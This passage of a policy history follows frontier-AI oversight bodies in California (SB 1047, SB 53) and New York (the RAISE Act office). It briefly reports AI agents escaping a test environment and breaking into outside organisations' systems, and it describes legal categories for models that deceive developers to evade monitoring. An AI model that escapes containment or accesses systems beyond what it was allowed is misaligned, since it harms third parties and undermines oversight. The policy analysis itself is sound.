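| Judge the quality of protocols mainly after a catastrophe | Makes quality a factor in judging reasonable care and limits penalties before harm, but allows injunctions | Mostly met |

If an original model had cost $500 million to train, Anthropic's formula would have set the fine-tuning minimum at $50 million, five times the figure in the bill.

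The amendments may have weakened the penalties more than Anthropic wanted. The company had accepted that the state could sue before any harm occurred if a developer broke or misrepresented its own protocol. The enrolled bill also allowed such lawsuits, but without the percentage penalties, so a company that ignored its own published plan could have faced little more than an order to follow it.

Anthropic (2024) concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. It thought a company like itself could feasibly comply. It particularly valued the requirement to adopt a safety protocol and be honest about it, because some companies still had no such policy and nothing stopped others from making misleading statements about theirs. It also thought liability tied to the quality of a protocol would push companies to invest in research to reduce risk.

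Its main remaining concern was that some of the Division's influence had survived in the auditing rules. The agency's safety guidance did not bind developers, but its regulations for auditors were binding, and every developer had to hire an auditor. The auditor had to measure compliance with all the bill's requirements for developers, including the duty of reasonable care, which has no precise technical meaning.

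Suppose the agency's guidance recommended that outside biologists test every covered model, and a company used an automated test instead. The company could lawfully have done this after considering the guidance. But if the agency's regulations required auditors to check how a developer had responded to the guidance, the auditor might have listed the missing test as a failure of reasonable care. The company would not have had to follow the auditor's recommendations, but it would have had to publish a redacted version of the critical report and send it to the Attorney General, who could have used the report to seek an injunction, or as evidence if a disaster happened later.

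The regulations were supposed to protect the integrity, independence, efficiency and effectiveness of audits, so a regulation that dictated how developers tested their models would have been open to challenge. The Board would also have had to approve it. Anthropic did not expect the arrangement to cause unnecessary enforcement before harm, but it was concerned that the text allowed both good and bad regulations. It thought that good ones could create clear standards and a working market for audits, while bad ones could distract auditors from safety.

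Without binding regulations, the audits would have been weaker, because a developer could have hired the least demanding auditor it could find. The bill backed the regulations with civil penalties for auditors who broke them intentionally or recklessly. The penalties started at up to $50,000 and reached at most $10 million for related violations. These amounts are small compared with the cost of a frontier model, but $50,000 could matter to an auditing firm, and a public finding of dishonesty could end its business.

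Anthropic also objected to the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions before any harm occurred. Lawmakers had not met its requests to change the rules on identifying customers of computing clusters, the short deadline for incident reports, or the whistleblower protections, which it thought people could abuse.

In the letter, Anthropic softened its July position on regulators in one respect. It wrote that detailed rules could make sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two to three years, and compared them with the rules for aircraft and cars. It also warned that serious misuse of AI could become possible in one to three years. On those estimates, the state might have needed experts to write detailed rules by 2026 or 2027, soon after the Division would have opened. A new office takes time to hire people and learn a subject, so waiting to create one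 until the rules were needed would have risked delaying them.

### Supporters stay with the bill

The sponsors did not publicly express regret over the Division's removal. Calvin presented it as one of several results of "productive conversations" with industry, academics and open-source developers, and wrote that the amended bill would still ensure safety at the frontier. He claimed that the most important tasks would continue, but not that the Government Operations Agency would do them better than the Division.

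His calm is understandable, because the amendments also gave supporters some things they had lacked. In the spring, the Future of Life Institute had complained that companies would grade their own homework. The final bill brought mandatory outside audits forward by two years, made the rules for auditors binding and made redacted reports public. For someone mainly worried about self-assessment, it was arguably better than the February version, which had a Division but did not require developers to hire outside auditors.

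After the Assembly passed the bill, Senator Scott Wiener's office announced that the two most cited AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, still supported it. Wiener called it a "light touch" measure that put into law commitments the largest AI companies had already made voluntarily. That description was easier to defend after the Division was removed, because critics could no longer argue that the bill created an office that would try to expand.

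Removing the Division did much less to satisfy the organized opposition. On August 23, eight days after the committee vote, CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024) still listed a coalition of business groups and leading California Democrats in Congress, including former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, among the bill's opponents. The article promoted the Encina study's warning about uncertain liability, a problem that existed with or without the Division. Under the amended bill, developers would still have had to defend their precautions in court, but without the office that was supposed to tell them in advance what the state expected.

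## The veto and a successor law without a new agency, September 2024 to 2025

SB 1047 no longer included the Division when it reached Governor Newsom in September 2024, so his veto was not a decision about the Division. The bill still included the Board of Frontier Models, but the reasons he gave for the veto were about other parts of the bill.

### What Newsom objected to

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose the models it covered. He thought that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. He also thought the bill ignored how people used a model, since it would have applied the same strict standards to a large model whether it made critical decisions or performed "the most basic functions".

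Newsom also wanted better evidence, writing that the state's rules should rest on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", presumably a study of what AI systems could do and how fast they were improving. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and disagreed with people who thought the state had no role. He called for safety protocols and for clear, enforceable consequences for bad actors.

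Newsom mentioned the Board once, in his opening summary of the bill, as "a state entity" that would oversee the development of large models. This overstated the Board's power, since it could only approve or reject another agency's regulations and guidance. He did not criticize the Board, and he did not mention the Government Operations Agency, the Attorney General or the outside audits. He also did not say who should enforce the consequences he wanted.

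Newsom did not cite the Board as a reason for his veto, but a governor does not have to list every reason, so his silence does not show whether he approved of it. Any claim that he vetoed SB 1047 because it created a regulator needs a source other than the veto message.

One of Newsom's reasons for the veto favors a regulator with some discretion. He wanted a framework that could keep pace with the technology, and a number in a statute cannot do that unless someone has the power to change it. The enrolled bill gave the Government Operations Agency that power over the computing thresholds, though Newsom did not discuss it. This would have answered only part of his criticism, because the $100 million minimum would still have excluded cheap, specialized models, and no computing threshold could have reflected how people used a model.

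Newsom named some public bodies whose work he valued. The U.S. AI Safety Institute was developing guidance on national security risks, and his own agencies were studying AI threats to California's critical infrastructure. He presented these bodies as sources of evidence for policymakers, not as supervisors of AI companies.

### The working group's advice on information and checking

On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that his administration had enlisted experts to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). They became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie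 Endowment for International Peace. The group published its final report on June 17, 2025.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in *SB 53 (Wiener)*, quoted the report at length. The working group noted that AI companies know more about their models' abilities and risks than anyone else. It compared this with the tobacco industry's control over its own research, and recommended making the companies' information accessible to "policymakers and external experts". It also saw a need for oversight of models that companies were still testing or using internally, because a capable model might learn to get around the controls on it.

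The group favored a system for reporting problems that appeared after release, which would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. It also emphasized independent evaluation of companies' safety practices. Supporters used the phrase "trust but verify" to describe this combination of published information and outside verification.

These recommendations describe who should have information, but the passages the committee quoted do not assign the work to a particular California office. The sponsors of Wiener's next bill acknowledged that the report did not endorse any specific legislation, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). Lawmakers could have used the group's principles to argue for a new agency or for dividing the work among existing ones.

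The group came closest to describing an expert regulator when it discussed thresholds. It wanted the state to be able to change both the threshold values and what they measured. It cited the European Union's AI Act, which lets the regulator consider factors other than computing power, such as a model's capabilities and number of users. The act also created a scientific panel that can warn the regulator about a risky model that falls outside the standard threshold. California had no such panel and did not create one in 2025.

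### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It had passed the Senate 37-0 in May and the Assembly 45-7 in September. SB 1047 had drawn 16 no votes in the Assembly.

The final text of *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer, and sets no minimum training cost. Most of the duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training such a model and took in more than $500 million in the previous year, together with their affiliates.

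A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model could be dangerous, what safeguards it uses, how it protects model weights and how it uses outside evaluators. When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Frontier developers with less revenue must publish only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses, but they must also report safety incidents. The duties took effect on January 1, 2026 (CalMatters, 2025).

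Incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which normally coordinates the state's response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The law covers four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
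- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades human control, or carries out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight.

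If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which might not be the Office of Emergency Services. For example, if a company discovered that a customer was using its model to prepare a poison attack, and this qualified as a critical safety incident, it might call the police the same day and file its report with the emergency office two weeks later. The Assembly committee thought law enforcement could respond faster.

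SB 53 did little to address Newsom's main complaint about SB 1047. It still selects models by the size of their training runs, regardless of how people use them. In September 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations similarly argued that the revenue test would miss small companies with dangerous models. They quoted the working group's warning against judging developers by general characteristics such as size.

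Newsom signed the bill anyway, which suggests he could accept a computing threshold if the duties attached were light enough. He may also have thought the working group had supplied the evidence that was missing in 2024. SB 53 dropped the Board along with the ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks, the shutdown requirement and the audits, so his signature does not show which change mattered to him.

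### Where the Division's tasks went

SB 53 divides oversight among three existing bodies. In the table, "later" means the enrolled version of SB 1047, after the August 2024 amendments redistributed the Division's powers.

| Task | Body under SB 1047 | Body under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Receive incident reports | The Division, later the Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services |
| Publish or summarize incidents | The Division, later nobody | Office of Emergency Services, yearly from 2027 |
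| Receive yearly compliance statements | The Division, later the Attorney General | Nobody |
| Receive regular summaries of risks from models used inside the company | Nobody | Office of Emergency Services |
| Update the definitions of who must comply | The Division, later the Government Operations Agency with the Board's approval | The Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
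| Issue safety guidance | The Division, later the Government Operations Agency with the Board's approval | Nobody |
| Accredit auditors or set rules for them | The Division, later the Government Operations Agency with the Board's approval | Nobody |
| Advise the Attorney General on violations | The Division, later nobody | Nobody |
| Sue developers | The Attorney General | The Attorney General |

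SB 53 gave the state two duties that the enrolled SB 1047 would not have. The Office of Emergency Services must review every incident report from a developer, which SB 1047 would not have required of the Attorney General. The office must also send the Governor and the Legislature a yearly summary without company names, similar to the one the Division would have produced for the public.

The summaries about internal use are also new. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets, a large developer must send the emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it is using itself. The Division could have learned of such risks from protocols and certifications, but it would not have received regular reports on them. The emergency office must keep the summaries confidential and limit access to staff who need them.

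The missing guidance matters more, because under SB 53 a company decides what its framework promises and the state can hold it only to those promises. A company that promises ten outside tests of each model and runs nine has broken the law, while a rival that promises two and runs both has complied. No office can tell the rival that two tests are too few, or even publish advice that recommends more. A company can also weaken its framework without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

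SB 53 does not require audits, so nobody accredits auditors. A large developer only has to explain how it uses third parties and how far they were involved in assessing each model. The law put most of the "trust" part of the working group's approach into effect, but it left verification to employees who report problems, outsiders who read the published documents, and the Attorney General. California returned to the subject of private auditors in 2026.

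The first version of SB 1047 would have placed the Division in the Department of Technology. Under SB 53, the department must recommend changes to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by January 1, 2027, and every year afterwards. It has to consider whether companies could tell in advance that the law would cover them and whether outsiders could check this. It cannot change the definitions itself, so if it recommended a lower threshold in December 2026 and lawmakers passed a bill in 2027, the change would normally take effect in January 2028.

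The department may also lack the information it needs. The emergency office can share incident reports with other state agencies but does not have to. The law encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving models below the 10^26 threshold, and those incidents would be the best evidence that the threshold is too high.

SB 53 provides for regulations only to let developers follow federal incident-reporting standards instead of California's. The emergency office can issue such regulations if the federal government adopts standards at least as strict as the state's. The business coalition that opposed SB 1047 had asked for something similar.

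### How the Attorney General's role shrank

For part of 2025, SB 53 would have given the Attorney General much of the work once proposed for the Division. A July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)*, describes a version in which the Attorney General received incident reports and could adopt regulations each year on which companies counted as large developers. Those regulations could not have covered companies with few resources or with models well behind the frontier. If such companies created a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General would have had to propose a solution to the Legislature.

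The committee added a requirement for yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The auditors would have checked whether a company had followed its own protocol, then sent the Attorney General a short summary.

Amendments on September 5 removed the audits and the power to make regulations, moved incident reports to the emergency office, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. According to the committee's September analysis, these and other changes were meant to address the opposition's concerns. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) likewise reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill. As in August 2024, late-session changes took discretion away from the state, although this time the bill had no new agency to remove.

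The amendments also narrowed the incidents that companies had to report. The July version would have required them to report any theft of a model's weights and any loss of control that damaged someone's property or finances. The final law requires them to report these incidents only if they cause death or injury, or if they also fall into another reportable category. If an emergency office learns of stolen weights only after someone has been hurt, it has little chance of preventing the harm.

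The committee called SB 53's final penalties "much more lenient" than SB 1047's. They are smaller, since SB 1047's maximum for a first violation started at about $10 million. But the largest penalties in the enrolled SB 1047 required harm or an imminent threat, and SB 53's do not, so the Attorney General can seek one from a company that ignores its own framework even if nobody is in danger.

### What SB 53 would cost

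The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (August 2025) gives the most detailed cost estimate. The Attorney General's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that on eight positions and outside consultants. The department said it would need additional funding to cover the cost.

The eight employees were to be attorneys, analysts, information technology specialists and legal secretaries. None would have had the job of testing AI models, so the department would probably have relied on its consultants for that expertise. Eight people is still close to the number a modest version of the Division might have needed to read filings from a handful of companies. SB 53 charges developers no fees to cover the cost.

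The estimate became outdated within weeks. It assumed that the Attorney General would receive and review the incident reports, but that work moved to the Office of Emergency Services. The Senate's floor analysis in September repeated the same figures and gave none for the emergency office, so the Legislature voted on the final bill without a published estimate of what the main recipient of the reports would spend.

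Planning CalCompute would have cost another $2.5 million, according to the Government Operations Agency. That is more than the Department of Justice expected to spend in a year overseeing developers. SB 53 made the CalCompute provisions depend on a later appropriation.

### Why Anthropic endorsed SB 53

Anthropic (2025) announced its support for SB 53 on September 8, three days after the amendments, and praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates." In 2024 it had only told Newsom that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

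Anthropic's main argument was that requiring everyone to disclose would reduce the competitive temptation to cut back on safety. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already published safety frameworks, but Anthropic argued that as their models became more powerful, each could gain by doing less safety work and disclosing less. It also liked the exemptions for smaller companies. It would have preferred federal legislation, but thought AI was advancing too quickly to wait for agreement in Washington.

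SB 53 closely resembles Anthropic's July 2024 proposal, including the 15-day deadline for incident reports. The biggest omission is the rule that would have made the quality of a company's plan a factor in court after a catastrophe. Existing liability law still applies, but SB 53 adds nothing to it.

Anthropic also wanted later improvements to the law. It wrote that developers should have to give more detail about their tests and that regulators "should have the ability to update rules as needed". The September 5 amendments had just taken a limited power of that kind away from the Attorney General. The request is also in tension with Anthropic's 2024 campaign against the Division, whose main remaining power at the time was to update the bill's thresholds. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic objected to a new and inexperienced office rather than to regulators updating rules, but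 the company did not say which regulator should make the updates.

### The record in 2026

Developers and members of the public can file reports with the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a portal on *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page of its California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The center coordinates the state government's cybersecurity work, so it is probably better prepared for a report about hacking than for one about a pathogen. Outsiders still know little about what Cal OES has received. The page does not list the number of reports, the reports themselves are exempt from public records requests, and the first yearly summary is not due until 2027.

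The California Department of Technology has taken the first step toward its recommendations by inviting public comment on the three definitions through an online form. Anyone could respond, including the companies that the definitions cover, and the department promised to review comments received before June 1, 2026.

The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has been the most visible of the three. In February 2026, he said his office was "beefing up" its expertise through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program", according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The program is the closest California has to a staff of AI supervisors. But Bonta discussed it alongside sexually explicit chatbots and chatbots that discuss suicide with users, so frontier safety may be only a small part of its work. A later Attorney General could also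 change or end the program, since it exists at Bonta's discretion.

The same month, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public accusation under SB 53, alleging that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026). The Midas Project argued that if OpenAI's rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, described the law's demands as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

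The Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state". No penalty under SB 53 appears to have followed by early October. To decide whether OpenAI broke its promise, the state has to interpret OpenAI's own document about tests the company designed, and it has no office like the Division to advise it.

A more serious problem emerged in the summer, when OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organizations. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack and that Wiener considered this a mistake.

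The definition of a critical safety incident explains much of the gap. A break-in that injures nobody and causes far less than $1 billion of damage does not fit the first three categories. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer, and a model can attack another company without deceiving its developer. The July 2025 version might have covered the hack, because it counted a loss of control that damaged someone's property or finances. A regulator with the power to change the definition could have fixed it without new legislation, but SB 1047 never gave the Division that power either.

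In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger protections against models getting around a developer's internal controls. The proposal would add to companies' duties but, as Engadget described it, did not include a new supervisor.

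Bonta then opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relayed a Politico report. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". In describing what he was watching for across the industry, he named consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights law, but not SB 53.

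He also had influence over OpenAI that he lacked over its competitors, because in 2025 he had helped clear the company's restructuring under a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. California's best tools for investigating the hack may therefore have been general laws and its agreement with OpenAI, rather than the law it had written for frontier AI.

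## New York's oversight office for frontier developers, 2025 to 2026

New York based its own frontier AI law on SB 53 but added a state office to oversee developers, which California had left out. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on December 19, 2025. The act's duties begin on January 1, 2027.

### How the office entered the law

The version that the Legislature passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), did not create an oversight office. Developers would instead have sent safety protocols and incident reports to the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The bill was otherwise much like SB 1047. It prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first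 violation and $30 million for later ones.

A New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that lawmakers will change it the next year through a "chapter amendment." Hochul opened the talks with a rewrite that copied SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). SB 53 created no office, so negotiators probably added New York's during the talks that followed. Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the bill with Assemblymember Alex Bores, later cited the new office and its broader authority as an improvement on California's law.

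His comment suggests, but doesn't prove, that lawmakers asked for the office, and Hochul had her own interest in one. On January 13, 2026, she proposed a wider Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT, which now administers the RAISE Act. Her stated objection to the June bill was that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). An office that writes rules could supply that detail, but in the passage quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), the remedy she named was standardized criteria for developers' safety frameworks.

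Hochul's announcement, reposted in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, promised an office that would "assess large frontier developers". In the amendment, "assessed" refers to charging developers for the cost of administering the law. The office has no express duty to evaluate safety work, though readers could easily take the announcement to mean that it would judge how safe the companies were.

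The amendment passed its second house on March 11, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed and replaced the June text.

### Registration and fees

The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, places the office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks, insurers and virtual currency companies. The office reports to the superintendent, who heads the department, and no board oversees it. Most of its work concerns large frontier developers, which the Act defines the same way as SB 53, including the $500 million revenue threshold.

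Such a company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the costs. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three people the state can contact. A privately held company must list every owner of at least 5 percent, but a publicly traded one lists only owners of at least 50 percent. The company renews the statement every two years, or earlier if it transfers ownership of the model or the information changes materially. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

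This filing requirement is close to a license in form, because a company that has not filed may not operate. But a license normally depends on meeting a standard, and the statement does not have to include anything about safety. The Act also gives no grounds for rejecting a complete and accurate statement.

The department divides the full cost of administering the Act among the developers in "pro rata shares", but the Act contains no formula for calculating them. If the work cost $6 million a year and six companies split it equally, each would owe $1 million. A split by revenue would charge the largest companies most of the cost.

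After a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information, and can collect any unpaid share. A full year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. The Attorney General could probably add a much larger penalty, because failing to send the state a required document is a separate violation.

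### Reports and rules

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. This period starts when a company has good reason to believe an incident has happened, so it cannot wait for its own investigation to finish. The office must review these reports and may review reports from the public. It can pass them to other agencies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. From 2028, it will send the Governor and legislative leaders a yearly report containing anonymized information about incidents and any recommended changes to the law.

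Large developers also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They do this every three months by default, as in California, but in New York the office has to agree to any other schedule. The department's current guidance requires each summary within 30 days of the end of the quarter, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

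New York's four kinds of reportable incident closely follow SB 53's, so its law probably has the same gap that left the Hugging Face break-in outside California's. The June 2025 version of New York's bill might have covered the break-in. It treated a model acting on its own, without a user's request, as an incident if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt.

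The office may be able to narrow this gap itself, because it can adopt regulations to implement the Act and consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The Act's examples of such requirements include information after an incident and copies of developers' safety frameworks. A rule requiring developers to report break-ins by their models would fit the Act's general wording, though a company could argue that the office was rewriting the Legislature's definition of an incident.

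The office's enforcement powers are much smaller. Only the Attorney General can seek the main penalties, which apply when a large developer withholds a required report, misleads the public or fails to follow its own framework. These penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The Act does not authorize the office to inspect a company, order a test or stop a release.

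### The office and the Division compared

The table uses the July 3, 2024 text of SB 1047, the last version that included the Frontier Model Division.

| Power or duty | Frontier Model Division | New York's office |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a public register of developers | No | Yes |
| Receive incident reports within 72 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Receive regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
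| Receive safety plans | Yes | Only if it adopts a rule requiring copies |
| Receive yearly certifications of compliance | Yes, under penalty of perjury | No |
| Issue guidance on preventing catastrophic harm | Yes, and developers must consider it | No express duty |
| Change the computing thresholds | Yes, every year from 2027 | No, but it can recommend changes |
| Add reporting duties by regulation | No | Yes, within the Act's purposes |
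| Issue guidance for auditors | Yes | No, because the Act does not require audits |
| Advise the Attorney General on violations | Yes | It considers forwarding reports |
| Charge developers for its costs | Yes | Yes |
| Fine developers | No | Yes, for failures in registration |

New York's office is therefore better able to collect information than the Division would have been, but less able to set standards. If a company had committed to too few outside tests in its framework, the Division could have recommended more. New York's office could probably require the company to disclose more about the tests it ran, but would struggle to use a reporting rule to make the company run others.

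### Why New York created an office when California did not

One possible reason is that New York put the office in a department that already had experience supervising private companies in a new technical field. Its acting superintendent, Kaitlin Asrow, had previously led the department's supervision of virtual currency companies. In *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*, Asrow (2026) told lawmakers that under her leadership the department had tripled the staff of its virtual currency team, issued 11 pieces of guidance and collected more than $200 million through enforcement. The Division would also have joined an existing body, but the two bodies California considered mainly serve the state government itself.

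Her record shows that the department was a practical choice, but not that it persuaded anyone to accept an office. Hochul, Gounardes and Bores did not cite the department's experience as a reason in their remarks at the signing. That experience is also in finance, and a bank examiner does not necessarily know how to judge a test for biological weapons risks.

Funding explains less of why New York got an oversight office and California did not. New York's Department of Financial Services already charged the financial firms it supervises for its costs, so it could extend that system to AI developers. But Wiener dropped the Division even though SB 1047 would have made developers pay for it.

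The office's limited duties are a more convincing reason. Anthropic had objected to the Division's mandate to set safety standards, and New York's office has no such mandate. The negotiations also removed the ban on unsafe releases and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent. In January 2026, Tech:NYC (2026), which represents the state's technology industry, said the proposal for DIGIT would give businesses a clear and consistent framework. It called the proposal "a forward-thinking move," which was more favorable than anything trade associations had said about the Division.

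But that praise was for a general office for digital policy, so it doesn't show that developers welcomed the power to add reporting duties. Some in the industry were still fighting the bill's supporters. In November 2025, a political group backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that it would oppose Bores's election to Congress.

Hochul said the RAISE Act "builds on California's recently adopted framework", and the two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Developers already had to prepare these documents for California, so the office added fees, a registration form and a shorter deadline to existing work. Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, written during the talks, called copying California's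 law "largely redundant" for this reason. Companies may have seen less reason to oppose the office because they already followed most of its rules, but this is a guess.

The order of events may also have mattered. The Division had to get through one committee after another while opponents lobbied against it and nobody knew whether Newsom would sign the bill. New York's office was part of a deal that the governor had already accepted, made after both houses had passed a tougher bill. Lawmakers were giving up much of that bill, and a new office was a gain they could show their supporters. Bores told City & State New York that the result proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". This explanation is also conjecture, but it fits how both sponsors defended the compromise.

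The later starting date probably did more to help the department hire staff than to win votes. The June bill would have taken effect in March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it. The amendment gave the department the extra time it needed by moving the date to January 2027.

### The office in late 2026

On September 21, 2026, Governor Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Department employees who knew about cybersecurity and AI had already been preparing for the law, and more full-time staff were to join them within weeks or months, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The state does not appear to have published a staffing target or a separate budget for the office.

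DIGIT will also have work besides frontier AI, and its small staff may have to divide its time between that and online safety. In February, Asrow described DIGIT as a "stand-alone office supported by DFS" and a central body for digital safety and technology policy. The RAISE Act requires an office within the department and does not mention DIGIT by name.

In September, the state told developers to register from November, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). The registration portal was open by late November, and the deadline is January 1, 2027. No count of registrations appears to be public. The state cannot yet fine companies for not registering, because the requirement is not in force. A spokesperson declined to say how the state would act against companies that fail to register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

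A new research center at Binghamton University, a state institution, may provide some of the technical expertise the office lacks. The center has $55 million in donations and other capital, and will review companies' safety frameworks with DIGIT. More than 80 scientists will contribute to its tests of advanced AI systems, but they can study only what developers disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. They will therefore struggle to check companies' confidential summaries about models used internally, unless the office shares those summaries.

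Attorney General Letitia James created her own AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). It will lead RAISE Act cases and give technical help to other investigators in her office. Under SB 1047, the Frontier Model Division would have given California's Attorney General similar help. The New York unit was still recruiting lawyers in late November, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026), and it will also handle cases involving scams, data privacy and chatbots.

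Hochul is considering additions to the law, including a requirement for "kill switches" that could isolate or shut down an out-of-control model. The office's current rulemaking power mostly covers carrying out the Act and collecting information, so such a requirement would probably need new legislation.

The main threat to the office comes from the federal government. Eight days before Hochul signed the Act, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws. The department joined a dispute over Colorado's AI law, which the state rewrote before any court ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a November 29 account of these disputes, mentions no lawsuit against New York's law.

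Congress could do the office more damage. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency and incident reporting, which are the office's main subjects. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, proposed in November that more protective state laws survive. If that proposal were adopted, New York could argue that its 72-hour deadline qualifies. If Congress passed the original wording and it displaced the RAISE Act's duties, the office would have little left to administer and few costs to charge to developers.

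## A proposed commission, private auditors and federal steps, 2026

While New York was adding an oversight office to its AI law, Alexander Oldham proposed a much stronger regulator in California, an AI Safety Commission with the power to delay new AI systems. On December 1, 2025, he filed the proposal as a ballot initiative, which goes to the voters if enough of them sign a petition. He withdrew it on February 26, 2026, so it never reached the ballot.

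California lawmakers considered a weaker AI commission of their own that year. They dropped it in August and told an existing agency to approve and register private auditors instead.

### What the commission could have done

*California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026) proposes regulating companies that meet three tests. A company must have its main frontier research operation, or at least 100 people working on frontier AI, in California. It must meet two of six measures of size, such as a value above $10 billion. It must also control an AI system above a capability threshold, which the commission would define and review at least once a year.

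Until the commission set its own threshold, a system would have qualified in any of three ways:

- its training took more than 10^26 operations;
- it could pass at least three professional licensing exams, such as those for lawyers and doctors;
- it could work on complex tasks for more than 48 hours without human help.

This partly answered Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored cheaper models, since a model could have met the threshold through its abilities alone. But the size tests would still have exempted a small company with a dangerous model.

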